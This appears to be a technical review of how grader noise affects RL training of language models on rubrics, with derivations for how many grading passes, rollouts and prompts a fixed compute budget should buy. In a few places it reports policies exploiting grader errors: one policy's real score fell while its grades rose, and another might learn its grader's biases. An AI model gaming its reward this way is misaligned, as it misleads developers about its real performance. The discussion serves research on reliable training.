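With up to 20% noise, the average stayed within one point of clean training, and at 30% it stayed within about two points. The intervals include losses of nearly 3 points at 20% and over 4 points at 30%, which are still small compared with the 40-point gain from training. In a single run per setting on multiple-choice science questions, 30% noise also did no visible harm, with a best score of 0.603, compared with 0.600 for clean rewards and 0.540 before training.

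Reversing a whole group is an unusual error because all 16 programs receive the wrong sign together and nothing cancels within the group. At 20% noise, about 10 of the 48 problems in each batch pushed the policy in the wrong direction, and the other 38 outweighed them. The sweep therefore shows errors averaging out across prompts and updates, and larger groups would not have helped. Noise that affects each rollout separately is closer to regrading noise, and at a rate of 10% it did more damage in a smaller set of runs.

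The set-up also makes training look somewhat more robust than it is. A response without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, which the noise never altered. Early in training, many responses reached the length limit before producing any code, so the policy could learn from this noise-free penalty to finish its answers. Plesner and colleagues could not separate that improvement from better programming.

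*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) trained OLMo-2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on grade-school mathematics for 80 updates, using groups of 8 rollouts. Exact rewards raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of individual verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, achieving 91% and 106% of the gain from exact rewards.

Hou then used the same noisy checker to pick answers. In best-of-32 selection, a model writes 32 answers to a question and submits the one the checker scores highest. On 512 questions, a perfect checker raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, accuracy reached only 53.1%, which is 57% of the possible gain. It fell short because false passes can outnumber correct answers on hard questions. If only one of the 32 answers is correct, a 10% flip rate produces about three false passes among the other 31, so picking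 at random among the passes finds the correct answer only about 27% of the time. A training update is less exposed to such errors because it draws on hundreds of answers instead of relying on one.

The comparison is better evidence of a difference between the two uses than of how little the noise harms training. Only one run used exact rewards, and the two noisy runs differ by almost 4 points, so a real loss of a tenth of the gain would be hard to detect. At a 30% flip rate, the two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain, measured on a different set of questions after 60 updates.

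Hou's software computed each flip from the text of the answer, so grading the same answer again would have returned the same error. Repeated grading therefore could not have helped in this experiment. New errors came only with new answers, so any cancelling of errors came from having many rollouts.

### Whether normalisation cancels the flips

Hou has an explanation for why 10% noise cost so little. If r is the true verdict, 1 or 0, and the checker flips it with probability ε, the expected reward is

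(1 − 2ε)r + ε

At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, a correct answer receives 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change GRPO's advantages. Hou concludes that normalisation exactly removes the flips' effect on the expected reward, leaving only some extra variance.

The trouble is that GRPO never sees expected rewards. It normalises the noisy rewards actually drawn, and their spread includes the flips. In a large group where a share p of the rollouts is correct, the variance of the noisy rewards is

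(1 − 2ε)² p(1 − p) + ε(1 − ε)

Hou's conclusion would follow if the first term were the whole variance, because its square root shrinks in step with the gap between correct and wrong answers. The second term comes from the flips themselves. Normalisation divides by that as well, which makes the expected advantages smaller still. As a fraction of their size under exact rewards, they are:

| Share of correct rollouts | 10% flips | 30% flips |
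|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.19 |

When half of the rollouts are correct, normalisation recovers none of the lost signal. On harder questions it makes the loss worse.

The whole-group flips in the programming experiment give an even cleaner counterexample. They produce the same expected rewards as separate flips, but each reversed group has exactly the same standard deviation as before. As Plesner and colleagues show, a group's advantages keep their correct values with probability 1 − ε and change sign with probability ε, so on average they shrink by the full factor of 1 − 2ε. At a 20% flip rate that leaves 60% of the signal. (The calculation leaves out groups that contain a format penalty.)

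Hou also credits Adam, the optimiser in both experiments, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. This would restore the signal if flips shrank every gradient by the same factor, but they weaken the useful part of the gradient and leave the random part about as large as before. Where the random part dominates, the typical size barely changes, so Adam restores very little.

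The losses were more likely small because noise slows learning and the runs were long enough to catch up. Hou chose 80 updates partly because accuracy in a longer run had nearly levelled off by then, at least for one of its two seeds. Plesner and colleagues describe their results as consistent with an earlier prediction that moderate noise mainly affects how fast a model learns. Slower learning would also explain why Hou's runs with 30% flips kept well over half of the gain even though their expected advantages had fallen to 40% or less.

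If so, comparing final scores misses some of the extra compute that grading errors require. If progress per update is proportional to the expected advantage and a fifth of the rollouts are correct, flipping 10% of the grades would mean about 37% more updates for the same progress, each needing new rollouts. More accurate grades could save some of that compute.

Both experiments added artificial noise to exact checkers instead of using a rubric grader. The noise affected good and bad answers at the same rate, regardless of their content. The true differences between answers were also large, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while answers to a rubric prompt often differ by only a criterion or two. Neither experiment compared repeated grades with extra rollouts at equal compute. The results support the claim that updates average out a good deal of random error, but they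 do not show that a new rollout is a better use of compute than another grade.

Plesner and colleagues came closer to rubric grading when they replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the policy's best score was 0.704, and its score fell to 0.652 by the end of training while the grades it received kept rising. Each result comes from one run, and the two graders differ in more than their error rates. But a policy that gets worse while its grades improve is learning from errors that consistently favour certain answers, and averaging over more rollouts does not remove those errors.

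## The case for grading each rollout several times

Grading the same rollouts several times shows which criteria the grader is guessing on, so a team can drop them from the reward. Guessed verdicts add random differences to every reward. The argument for single grades relies on regrading noise cancelling out over many rollouts, but extra rollouts only dilute the noise from these criteria, while dropping them removes it.

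*RAR²* makes the strongest case for repeated grading. It sorts criteria by whether the grader repeats its verdict on the same rollout and whether verdicts differ between rollouts. A single grading pass cannot show whether a criterion has both properties, so training on single grades rewards some rollouts for favorable verdicts they received by chance.

### How often graders change their verdicts

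Yin and colleagues measured instability while training a 4-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They classified each criterion as stable or unstable separately for each group of 16 rollouts. More than 40% of these classifications were unstable, even with the grader set to high reasoning effort.

A criterion counts as unstable when the variance of its verdicts on the same rollout averages more than 0.05 across rollouts. With 16 rollouts and five passes, one dissenting verdict on each of five rollouts is enough, which is only 5 of the 80 verdicts. Suppose eight rollouts fail a criterion on every pass and the other eight pass it, five of them with a single dissenting fail. That criterion is unstable, yet its estimated reliability is 0.76 with one pass and 0.94 with five. The 40% figure shows that graders often give inconsistent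 verdicts, but much less than 40% of the reward may be noise.

The effect of grader inconsistency depends on how much the rollouts' true scores differ. Yin and colleagues graded 100 fixed answers four times, and between 40% and 76% of the totals stayed the same. The average standard deviation of an answer's total across the four gradings was 1.45 points with GPT-6 Astra, 3.06 with Claude Opus 5 and 5.42 with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. If the true scores of a prompt's rollouts had a standard deviation of 5 points, the reliability of a single grading would be about 0.92, 0.73 and 0.46, respectively. Averaging five gradings would raise DeepSeek's reliability to 0.81, but Astra's has little room to improve.

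Even when a grader rarely changes its verdict on any one criterion, its total score can change often if the rubric is long. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a Gemini model graded 435 geometry exams four times on 28 criteria. On most criteria about equations, coordinates or numerical values, all four runs agreed for at least 96% of students. Agreement was lower, at 88.3% and 91.5%, on criteria for judging whether a written proof was sufficient. If every criterion had 97% agreement and the changes were independent, only 43% of students would receive the same total all four times.

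Other graders rarely change their verdicts. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about codebases five times, and all five passes agreed on 99.2% of 510 verdicts. Only about four verdicts varied, so at least 26 of the 30 answers kept the same total. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) reports a similar test on proposed code changes, with GPT-5 as the grader. Over five passes, the verdict changed at least once on 2 of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9 of 100 written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. Both papers attribute this consistency to criteria that each check one thing and make sense on their own. A team with such a rubric would probably gain more from rewriting the few vague criteria than from grading everything again.

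Noise makes up a larger share of the variation in scores within a GRPO group than across a benchmark, so a low share in benchmark scores doesn't show that it is low within a group. In data that *Benchmark Factory* (2026) draws on, up to one verdict in six changed between identical runs, but differences between repeated runs explained almost none of the variation in scores. Differences between tasks explained 65% to 73% of it, and these are absent within a GRPO group because every rollout attempts the same task.

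Whether a team grades criteria jointly or separately also affects how often verdicts change. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) graded answers from training runs five times on each criterion. Putting all the criteria into one call lowered agreement between passes in seven of eight settings. They also compared the two methods directly in training, which the earlier studies of joint grading had not done. Separate calls produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, mostly by small margins, and the largest losses from joint grading came with a weak 3-billion-parameter grader. A team that switches to joint grading so that it can run five passes may therefore make each pass noisier.

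However, more repeatable verdicts did not always train a better policy. Graders that returned only a verdict were the most consistent when grading was repeated, but they produced the best policy in only 3 of 16 settings, compared with 12 for graders that gave a verdict and then explained it.

### How the filter works

The method in *RAR²* uses repeated verdicts to decide, for each prompt and each criterion, whether that criterion should count in the reward. With 16 rollouts and five passes it works as follows:

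1. The grader judges every rollout five times on the whole rubric. For each criterion, the software counts how many of the five verdicts on each rollout were passes, which gives 16 counts from 0 to 5.
2. The software fits a Beta–Binomial model to those counts. The model assumes that the rollouts' pass probabilities follow a Beta distribution and that the five verdicts on each rollout are independent. The distribution has two unknowns: the average pass rate μ and the single-pass reliability φ.
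3. The fit starts from a prior, a set of assumptions about μ and φ before any verdicts arrive. Every value of μ is equally likely, while low values of φ are more likely than high ones, with density 4(1 − φ)³. Combining the prior with the counts gives a probability for every pair of values.
4. From these the software computes R, the probability that the average of five verdicts has a reliability of at least one half. At that level, contrast between rollouts is at least as large as the noise that remains after averaging.
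5. If R is below 0.55, the criterion drops out of the reward for all 16 rollouts. The reward is the weighted average of the remaining criteria, each scored by its average over the five passes.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, the condition in step 4 is the same as

φ ≥ 1 / (K + 1)

With five passes, φ only has to reach 1/6, or about 0.17. The earlier example criterion, with a φ of about 0.2, would just meet this condition if the software used the exact value of φ. The condition does not depend on the pass rate, so a criterion for a rare mistake can stay in as long as the grader detects that mistake consistently.

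On one made-up criterion, eight rollouts pass all five gradings and eight pass none. On another, eight rollouts pass three of five gradings and eight pass two. R is close to 1 for the first criterion and below 0.01 for the second, so the filter keeps the first and removes the second.

With no verdicts, the prior puts R at 0.48, slightly below the threshold. The method therefore needs separate rules for thin evidence, and these favour keeping criteria. If fewer than three rollouts have complete sets of verdicts, all the criteria stay. If the filter would remove every criterion with a positive weight, it removes none. Criteria with a weight of 8 or more, positive or negative, always stay, even when the verdicts on them are noisy. This keeps the rubric's most important requirements in the reward, along with any noise in their verdicts.

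### What the policies gained

Yin and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, with these settings. They used HealthBench, the finance and law tasks of PRBench, and $OneMillion-Bench, which covers five professional fields. There were five sets of test questions, and each result is an average over three training runs.

Adding the filter to the weighted-average reward raised the average test score by 3.09 points for the smaller policy (from 30.62 to 33.71) and by 3.66 points for the larger one (from 43.85 to 47.51). Both policies improved on all five test sets, by between 2.09 and 4.77 points, and the standard deviation between runs was below one point throughout.

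The same model graded answers in training and testing, so a policy could have raised its score by learning that grader's biases. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in blind comparisons of the smaller policy's two versions, human experts also preferred answers from the one trained with the filter. On 100 HealthBench questions, they preferred its answer 72 times and the other version's 9 times, with 19 ties. On 100 PRBench questions, they preferred its answer 79 times and the other version's 18 times, with 3 ties.

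The filter also beat POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts received different verdicts but does not check whether those differences are repeatable. POW3R scored 1.48 points above the unfiltered reward with the smaller policy and 1.76 with the larger one, so unchecked differences still contain useful information. The filter scored another 1.61 and 1.90 points above POW3R. Its lead was largest with the weakest grader. On HealthBench, the smaller policy's score was 4.3% higher than with POW3R when the grader used high reasoning effort and 6.7% higher when it used low effort. On PRBench, the lead at low effort was 12.2%.

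### Filtering and averaging

The unfiltered baseline also averages K verdicts per criterion, apparently with the same K = 5, so these gains measure the value of removing criteria, not of averaging repeated grades.

The two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each with a pass rate of one half. The grader gives the same verdict every time on six of them, and its verdict on the other four is a coin toss. If the criteria are independent, the reward has a reliability of 0.60 with one pass. Averaging five passes raises it to 0.88, and removing the four coin-toss criteria raises it to 1. Averaging accounts for most of the gain in this example, but the main results of *RAR²* correspond only to the last step, removing criteria.

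Several further experiments test whether the filter helps because it picks the right criteria. All of them used the smaller policy:

| Reward in training | HealthBench | PRBench, standard | PRBench, hard | OneMillion, global | OneMillion, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.23 | 39.56 | 18.67 | 23.57 | 25.06 |
| Threshold 0.40 | 46.71 | 40.12 | 18.85 | 23.98 | 25.34 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 49.71 | 43.01 | 20.76 | 26.11 | 28.96 |
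| Threshold 0.70 | 44.62 | 39.54 | 18.49 | 23.11 | 24.79 |
| Simpler variance estimate | 48.65 | 42.57 | 20.36 | 25.91 | 28.45 |
| Random removal | 43.09 | 38.85 | 12.26 | 19.33 | 22.72 |

At a threshold of 0.40, the filter removed less than 2% of criteria and raised scores by at most 0.56 points. At 0.70, it removed 26% of criteria on HealthBench and about 12% on the other two benchmarks, and every score was 0.02 to 1.61 points below the unfiltered baseline. A noisy criterion can still contain real contrast between rollouts, which is lost along with the noise when the criterion is removed.

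The useful range of thresholds seems narrow, and a new grader or dataset could shift it. Yin and colleagues chose 0.55 because the share of removed criteria rises steeply at higher values, but they compared thresholds on the same test sets they used for the main results. Picking the best of three thresholds this way could make the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new questions.

The simpler method estimates variance without the Beta–Binomial model, by subtracting the expected noise from the observed variance between rollouts' average verdicts. It keeps a criterion if its estimated reliability is at least one half. This version gained between 1.69 and 3.39 points over the baseline, so most of the benefit does not depend on the Beta–Binomial model.

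Random removal did worse than no filter on all five sets. It removed the same share of criteria as the 0.55 filter, so the filter's improvement cannot come just from shortening the rubric. But the control was at a disadvantage because it fixed the criteria to remove from each prompt before training. The policy was never rewarded for meeting them, yet the tests scored it on the complete rubric. The reliability filter decides again each time a prompt comes up, so a removed criterion can return. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a fairer form of random removal, which draws a new selection at every training step and leaves the expected advantages unchanged apart from their scale. The reliability filter's lead over that control would probably be smaller.

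Yin and colleagues also compared the training verdicts with experts' labels and reported a larger improvement than filtering alone could produce. On PRBench, agreement with the experts rose from 72% without the filter to 96% with it. False passes and false fails together fell from 27.8% of all items to 1.8%, but the filter removed only about 15% of items. Even if every removed item had been a mistake, 12.7% of items would still have had the wrong verdict. Something other than removal must have differed between the two sets of verdicts, so the rise in agreement is weak evidence of how much the filter itself helps.

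*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for removing doubtful grades. The study combined two different graders instead of repeating one. On health questions, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone and 0.338 with DeepSeek V3.1 alone. Averaging the two graders' ratings gave 0.307. Also setting the advantage to zero for the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the graders disagreed most raised the score to 0.347.

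Mixing a better grader with a worse one differs from reducing one grader's noise, so the middle result does not count against averaging repeated passes. The benefit of filtering is uncertain. On a 1,000-question subset, the score was 0.314 with no rollouts filtered, 0.273 with 2%, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. Ignoring 2% of rollouts is unlikely to lower the score by four points by itself. Scores probably vary by several points between training runs, and some of the gain at 5% may be luck. On science questions, where the researchers did train five times per setting, the best combination of averaging and filtering was not significantly better than the best single grader.

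A softer alternative is to reduce a doubtful criterion's weight instead of removing it. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts the same grading question to the grader in several paraphrases and weights each criterion based on how uncertain the verdicts are. This avoids a sharp threshold but still takes several grader calls per criterion. It also measures sensitivity to wording as well as ordinary regrading noise.

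### What the results for different repeat counts show

Yin and colleagues also trained both policies with different values of K. Scores improved substantially once K reached 2 and levelled off by K = 5. Raising K from five passes to seven took 40% more grader calls and changed the scores by at most 0.54 points. In three of the four combinations of policy and benchmark, the score fell.

K affects both the filter and the noise in the average, so this curve does not isolate the value of each extra grade. The filter cannot run at K = 1, so moving from one pass to several introduces averaging and filtering together. Comparing unfiltered rewards at K = 1 and K = 5 would isolate the effect of averaging. The K = 1 end of the curve and the main baseline appear to provide those two conditions, but the paper's analysis of K does not compare them.

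The filter also becomes more lenient as K grows. A criterion needs a φ of at least 1/3 with two passes, 1/6 with five and 1/8 with seven. Before any verdicts arrive, the prior gives this condition a probability of

(K / (K + 1))⁴

which is 0.20 for K = 2, 0.48 for K = 5 and 0.59 for K = 7. If the threshold stayed at 0.55 throughout, a criterion needed strong evidence to survive at K = 2, while at K = 7 it would survive unless the evidence counted against it. The flat stretch between five and seven passes could mean that further averaging had little left to add. It could also mean that any gain from averaging was offset by a filter that let more noisy criteria through.

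The group size stayed at 16 in all of these runs, so K = 5 took five times as many grading passes as K = 1, and the extra compute was added to the existing budget. If a rollout takes 2.5 times as much compute as a grading pass, as estimated earlier from the hardware, the compute for 16 rollouts with five passes each would cover about 34 rollouts with one pass each. Yin and colleagues did not train a policy that way, so their results cannot show which use of the compute would have raised its scores more.

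## How many grading passes a fixed budget should buy

We can calculate whether repeated grades or extra rollouts give a less noisy update for the same compute, because survey statisticians solved the same problem long ago.

A survey team that wants to know average household income can visit more villages or interview more households in each village. A second interview in the same village needs no further travel, but neighbours tend to have similar incomes, so it adds less information than an interview somewhere new. Suppose an extra village costs C₁, an extra household costs C₂, and incomes within a village have a correlation of ρ. Yansaneh, in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, gives the textbook optimum for the number of households per village:

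√( (C₁/C₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

In rubric training, a rollout corresponds to a village and a grading pass to an interview. The correlation ρ becomes φ, the reliability of a single pass. The following analysis applies this survey theory to grading. It does not come from experiments on rubric-based training, and real training only partly meets its assumptions.

### Deriving the best repeat count

Let a be the compute needed to generate and train on one rollout, and b the compute needed for one grading pass, so that a/b is the ratio λ from earlier. Let S be how much a prompt's rollouts differ in total rubric score, and N the regrading noise in that total on a single pass. S replaces V in the earlier variance formula, and V now stands for variation between prompts.

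With K independent passes, the variance of the rewards is S + N/K. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analyze a method that compares each of a prompt's n rollouts with the average of the others. They prove that if the size of a rollout's gradient is unrelated to its reward, the gradient variance from one prompt is proportional to the reward variance divided by n − 1. With a baseline fixed in advance, the divisor is n. They studied exact right-or-wrong rewards, but independent regrading noise just adds to the reward variance.

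A budget C pays for n = C/(a + Kb) rollouts. The gradient variance is therefore proportional to

(S + N/K) / n = (S + N/K)(a + Kb) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

Sa + Nb + SbK + Na/K

Only the last two depend on K. SbK grows with every pass because the budget then covers fewer rollouts, while Na/K shrinks because each reward is less noisy. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

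K* = √(Na / (Sb))

K has to be a whole number. Going from K passes to K + 1 adds Sb and removes Na/(K(K + 1)), so it pays when

Na/(Sb) > K(K + 1)

A second pass is therefore worthwhile when Na/(Sb) is above 2, a third when it is above 6, a fourth above 12 and a fifth above 20. If K* is below 1, a single pass is best. The university lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) give the same advice for surveys.

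With a fixed baseline, regrading does not change the expected gradient, so lower variance for the same compute is a clear gain. The formula for K* does not include the size of the budget, so a larger budget changes only the number of rollouts. Yansaneh makes the same point about surveys, where a larger budget changes only the number of villages.

Since N/S equals (1 − φ)/φ, the best repeat count depends only on the reliability of the total score and the cost ratio. Four cases show how the two combine:

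| Reliability φ | Cost ratio a/b | Na/(Sb) | Best K | Variance with five passes, relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.51 |

Repeated grading is justified only when the grader is noisy and grading passes take little compute compared with a rollout. Only the second row meets both conditions. In that row, a budget worth 80 grading passes covers either 16 rollouts graded once each or 10 rollouts graded four times each, and the 10-rollout plan has 36% less variance.

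The variance also changes only a little near the optimum. In that row, three or five passes give a variance within about 2% of the minimum, and two passes already reduce the variance by 28%. A team therefore needs only rough estimates of φ and the cost ratio.

Judging by the hardware in *RAR²*, a rollout took about 2.5 times as much compute as a grading pass for the smaller policy and about 10 times as much for the larger. Five passes then minimise the variance only if φ, the reliability of a single pass, is between 0.08 and 0.11 for the smaller policy or between 0.25 and 0.33 for the larger. The three newer graders that Yin and colleagues tested for stability are probably more reliable than that. If we again assume that the true scores of a prompt's rollouts have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that every grader uses the same compute per pass, the best number of passes with DeepSeek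 4.1 Flash is two for the smaller policy and three for the larger. With Claude Opus 5 it is one and two, and with GPT-6 Astra it is one for both. Five passes seem to be more than noise reduction alone would justify, but the filter in *RAR²* also needs repeats to find unreliable criteria, which the formula does not take into account.

The formula fails when the contrast is close to zero. K* then grows without limit, but rollouts that do not differ give the policy nothing to learn, so the team would do better to skip the prompt. The lecture notes have a matching rule for surveys, which is to measure every member of the few clusters sampled if the clusters barely differ. That rule makes sense for estimating an average, but not for training.

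### Why longer rubrics need fewer repeats

The φ in this formula is the reliability of the total score, which depends on the number of criteria. Suppose a rubric has m equally weighted criteria, each with contrast s and noise ν, and the reward is the average of the m verdicts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the noise in the total is ν/m.

The contrast can shrink too, because a rollout that is better on one criterion may be worse on the next. How much it shrinks depends on c, the correlation between a rollout's pass probabilities on different criteria. If errors within one pass have a correlation of d, the two quantities are

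S = (s/m)(1 + (m − 1)c)

N = (ν/m)(1 + (m − 1)d)

If c and d are equal, the rubric's length makes no difference to N/S. A longer rubric helps when good rollouts tend to be good on many criteria and errors have little in common. The table below assumes a reliability of 0.2 on each criterion, c = 0.3 and a cost ratio of 4:

| Criteria | N/S, independent errors | Best K | N/S, errors correlated at 0.1 | Best K |
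|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 3 |

One grading pass can be enough for a 30-criterion rubric, even when the reliability of single criteria would suggest four, because independent errors partly cancel in the total score. Even a small correlation between errors prevents much of this cancellation, because it applies to every pair of criteria.

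Separate calls therefore favour a single pass, because their errors are more independent and each pass takes more compute, while joint calls favour repeats. With the compute ratios from the earlier 30-criterion example (about 0.5 for separate calls and nearly 6 for a joint call) and the values in the bottom row, the best repeat count would be one for separate calls with independent errors and three for joint calls with correlated errors.

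### A single pass-or-fail criterion

With a single criterion, a team can take a majority vote instead of an average. Suppose each grading pass gives the wrong verdict with probability ε, independently of the others. A vote of three passes is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. Voting therefore reduces error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% to 2.8%, 10.4% and 21.6%.

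Unlike an average, a vote changes the expected reward as well as its variance. The gap in expected reward between a good rollout and a bad one is 1 − 2ε, so fewer errors make the gap wider. The fair comparison is therefore the squared gap divided by variance and cost. Since half of the rollouts pass, the variance of a single verdict is 0.25, and so is the variance of a vote. If ε₃ is the error rate of the vote, three passes beat spending the same money on more rollouts when

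(1 − 2ε₃)² / (1 − 2ε)² > (a + 3b) / (a + b)

For an error rate of 10%, the left side is (0.944/0.8)², or 1.39, so the vote wins if b/a is below 0.24. In other words, a rollout has to cost at least four times as much as a grading pass. The table gives the break-even prices for voting and for averaging:

| Error rate of one pass | Vote of three beats one pass if b/a is below | Average of three beats one pass if b/a is below | Average of two beats one pass if b/a is below |
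|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.63 |

Voting is slightly better than averaging when the grader is accurate, because it corrects a lone mistake completely. Averaging is much better when the grader is inaccurate, because a 2–1 split is weak evidence and voting gives it the same score as a unanimous verdict. The two methods are almost equal at a 20% error rate.

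The same three-pass vote takes less compute if the grader makes the third pass only when the first two disagree, because a third pass cannot change the result when they agree. The first two disagree for 18% of rollouts at a 10% error rate, 32% at 20% and 42% at 30%. The break-even compute for one grading pass, as a multiple of the compute for one rollout, rises to 0.50, 1.29 and 2.52, which is about double the earlier values or more. This saving depends on grading each criterion in a separate call. If one joint call covers ten criteria and each verdict has a 10% error rate, two passes agree on all ten only about 14% of the time, so about 86% of rollouts would need the third call.

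The result also depends on how many rollouts pass. If only 5% truly pass and the error rate is 10%, the contrast is much smaller but the noise is unchanged. Averaging two passes then beats using one whenever b/a is below 1.48, compared with 0.28 when half the rollouts pass. Repeated grading is therefore more useful for criteria that few or nearly all rollouts meet than for criteria that split the group evenly. These figures assume that the grader's errors are independent across passes. Voting can't remove an error that the grader repeats every time.

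### Spending on more prompts

The budget can also go to more prompts. Different prompts push the policy in different directions, so an update based on a few prompts depends partly on which ones it includes. Neither regrading nor sampling more rollouts from the same prompts reduces this dependence.

In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) split the gradient variance into within-prompt and between-prompt parts. They prove that, for a fixed total number of rollouts and a fixed baseline, the within-prompt part stays the same however the rollouts are divided among prompts, while the between-prompt part grows in proportion to the number of rollouts per prompt. Variance is therefore lowest when each rollout uses a different prompt.

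Grading noise fits into the same decomposition. Let V be the between-prompt variance, in the same units as S and N. An update with P prompts and G rollouts per prompt has variance V/P + (S + N/K)/(PG) and costs PG(a + Kb). Multiplying the variance by the cost gives

(S + GV + N/K)(a + Kb)

This is the earlier expression with S + GV in place of S, so the best repeat count falls to

K* = √( Na / (b(S + GV)) )

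In the case where four passes were best (φ = 0.2 and a cost ratio of 4, with S = 0.2 and N = 0.8), groups of 16 rollouts give:

| Between-prompt variance V | Na/(b(S + GV)) | Best K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.0125 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

Even if V is only one sixteenth of S, the best number of grading passes drops from four to three, because the formula multiplies V by the group size. If V is as large as S, a single pass is best despite the noisy grader. A new prompt with 16 rollouts reduces all three kinds of variance, while another grading pass reduces only N.

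Choi and colleagues tested the effect on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. At several points in training, they compared sampling one rollout from each of many prompts with sampling eight rollouts from each of an eighth as many prompts. Sampling eight rollouts per prompt always gave higher gradient variance, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains instead of mathematics alone. The rewards were exact, so only the prompts and rollouts contributed variance. But the budget didn't count the eight additional rollouts used for each prompt's baseline, and the plan with more prompts needed eight times as many of these.

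GRPO cannot sample one rollout per prompt, because it needs a group to compute its baseline. Using the n − 1 divisor from Nguyen and colleagues, the variance at fixed cost is lowest when

G = 1 + √((S + N/K) / V)

With V = 0.05 in the example above, the best group size is five or six with one grading pass and about four with four passes. A noisier reward needs a larger group because it also makes the group mean noisier. Choi and colleagues avoid using a large group by predicting the baseline from the policy's internal states. With equal compute, their method with two rollouts per prompt outperformed a GRPO variant with eight.

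The largest training study, *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), supports the opposite conclusion. It used about 120,000 GPU-hours to vary the number of problems per update, rollouts per problem (the group size) and updates while keeping total rollouts equal. Its rewards were exact, so it did not vary how many times each rollout was graded. With 32 problems per update, the best group size rose with the budget and reached 512 on easy problems. With each update fixed at 8,192 rollouts, fewer problems with larger groups also worked better in longer runs on easy problems. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern for groups of 4 to 32, with small groups better at low budgets and large ones at high budgets.

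On easy problems, varying the group size changed the validation score by up to 9.2%, while varying the number of problems changed it by up to 1.9%. On hard problems the two effects were similar, at 3.1% and 2.2%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of large groups to reduced interference between problems. An update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another, and larger groups led to more even progress. The variance of a single update does not capture this interference.

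The two studies also differ in that Choi and colleagues measured noise in one update, while Cheng and colleagues measured the policy after many updates that reused the same few thousand problems. In such a run, a problem missing from one update appears in a later one, so some of the between-prompt variance probably cancels. Cheng and colleagues suggest using more problems per update when a run cannot go over its data several times.

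When rewards are pass or fail, small groups are also more likely to provide no training signal because all their rollouts receive the same reward. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of this as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where G is the number of rollouts and p is the chance of success. At p = 0.1, this is 66% for four rollouts, 43% for eight and 19% for sixteen. Rubric scores have more possible values, so complete ties should be less common.

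New prompts may also be hard to get. *RAR²* used 550 training prompts from PRBench and 200 from $OneMillion-Bench, with rubrics written by experts, and trained on each set for 12 epochs. A team with so few prompts can put more of them in each update, but it soon runs out of new ones. The formula without V gives an upper limit on the repeat count, and the formula with V shows how far the count could fall if prompts were plentiful and rarely reused.

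### Giving some rollouts more passes than others

So far every rollout has had the same number of passes, although some are much harder to grade than others. Suppose four rollouts have regrading noise with standard deviations of 3, 1, 1 and 1 points, and the team can afford 12 passes in total. An average of Kᵢ passes over rollout i has an expected squared error of σᵢ²/Kᵢ, where σᵢ is its standard deviation. The best way to divide the passes depends on which error the team wants to reduce:

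| Rule | Passes per rollout | Total squared error | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Proportional to standard deviation | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Proportional to variance | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |

Allocating passes in proportion to standard deviation minimizes the total error. Allocating them in proportion to variance makes all four errors equal, which minimizes the largest error, but in this example the total is no lower than with equal passes.

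Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, chose to minimise the worst error. The variances are not known in advance, so their algorithm starts by grading every answer the same number of times. It then repeatedly grades the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to passes so far. The variance estimate is deliberately high, to avoid giving too few passes to an answer whose early grades agreed by chance.

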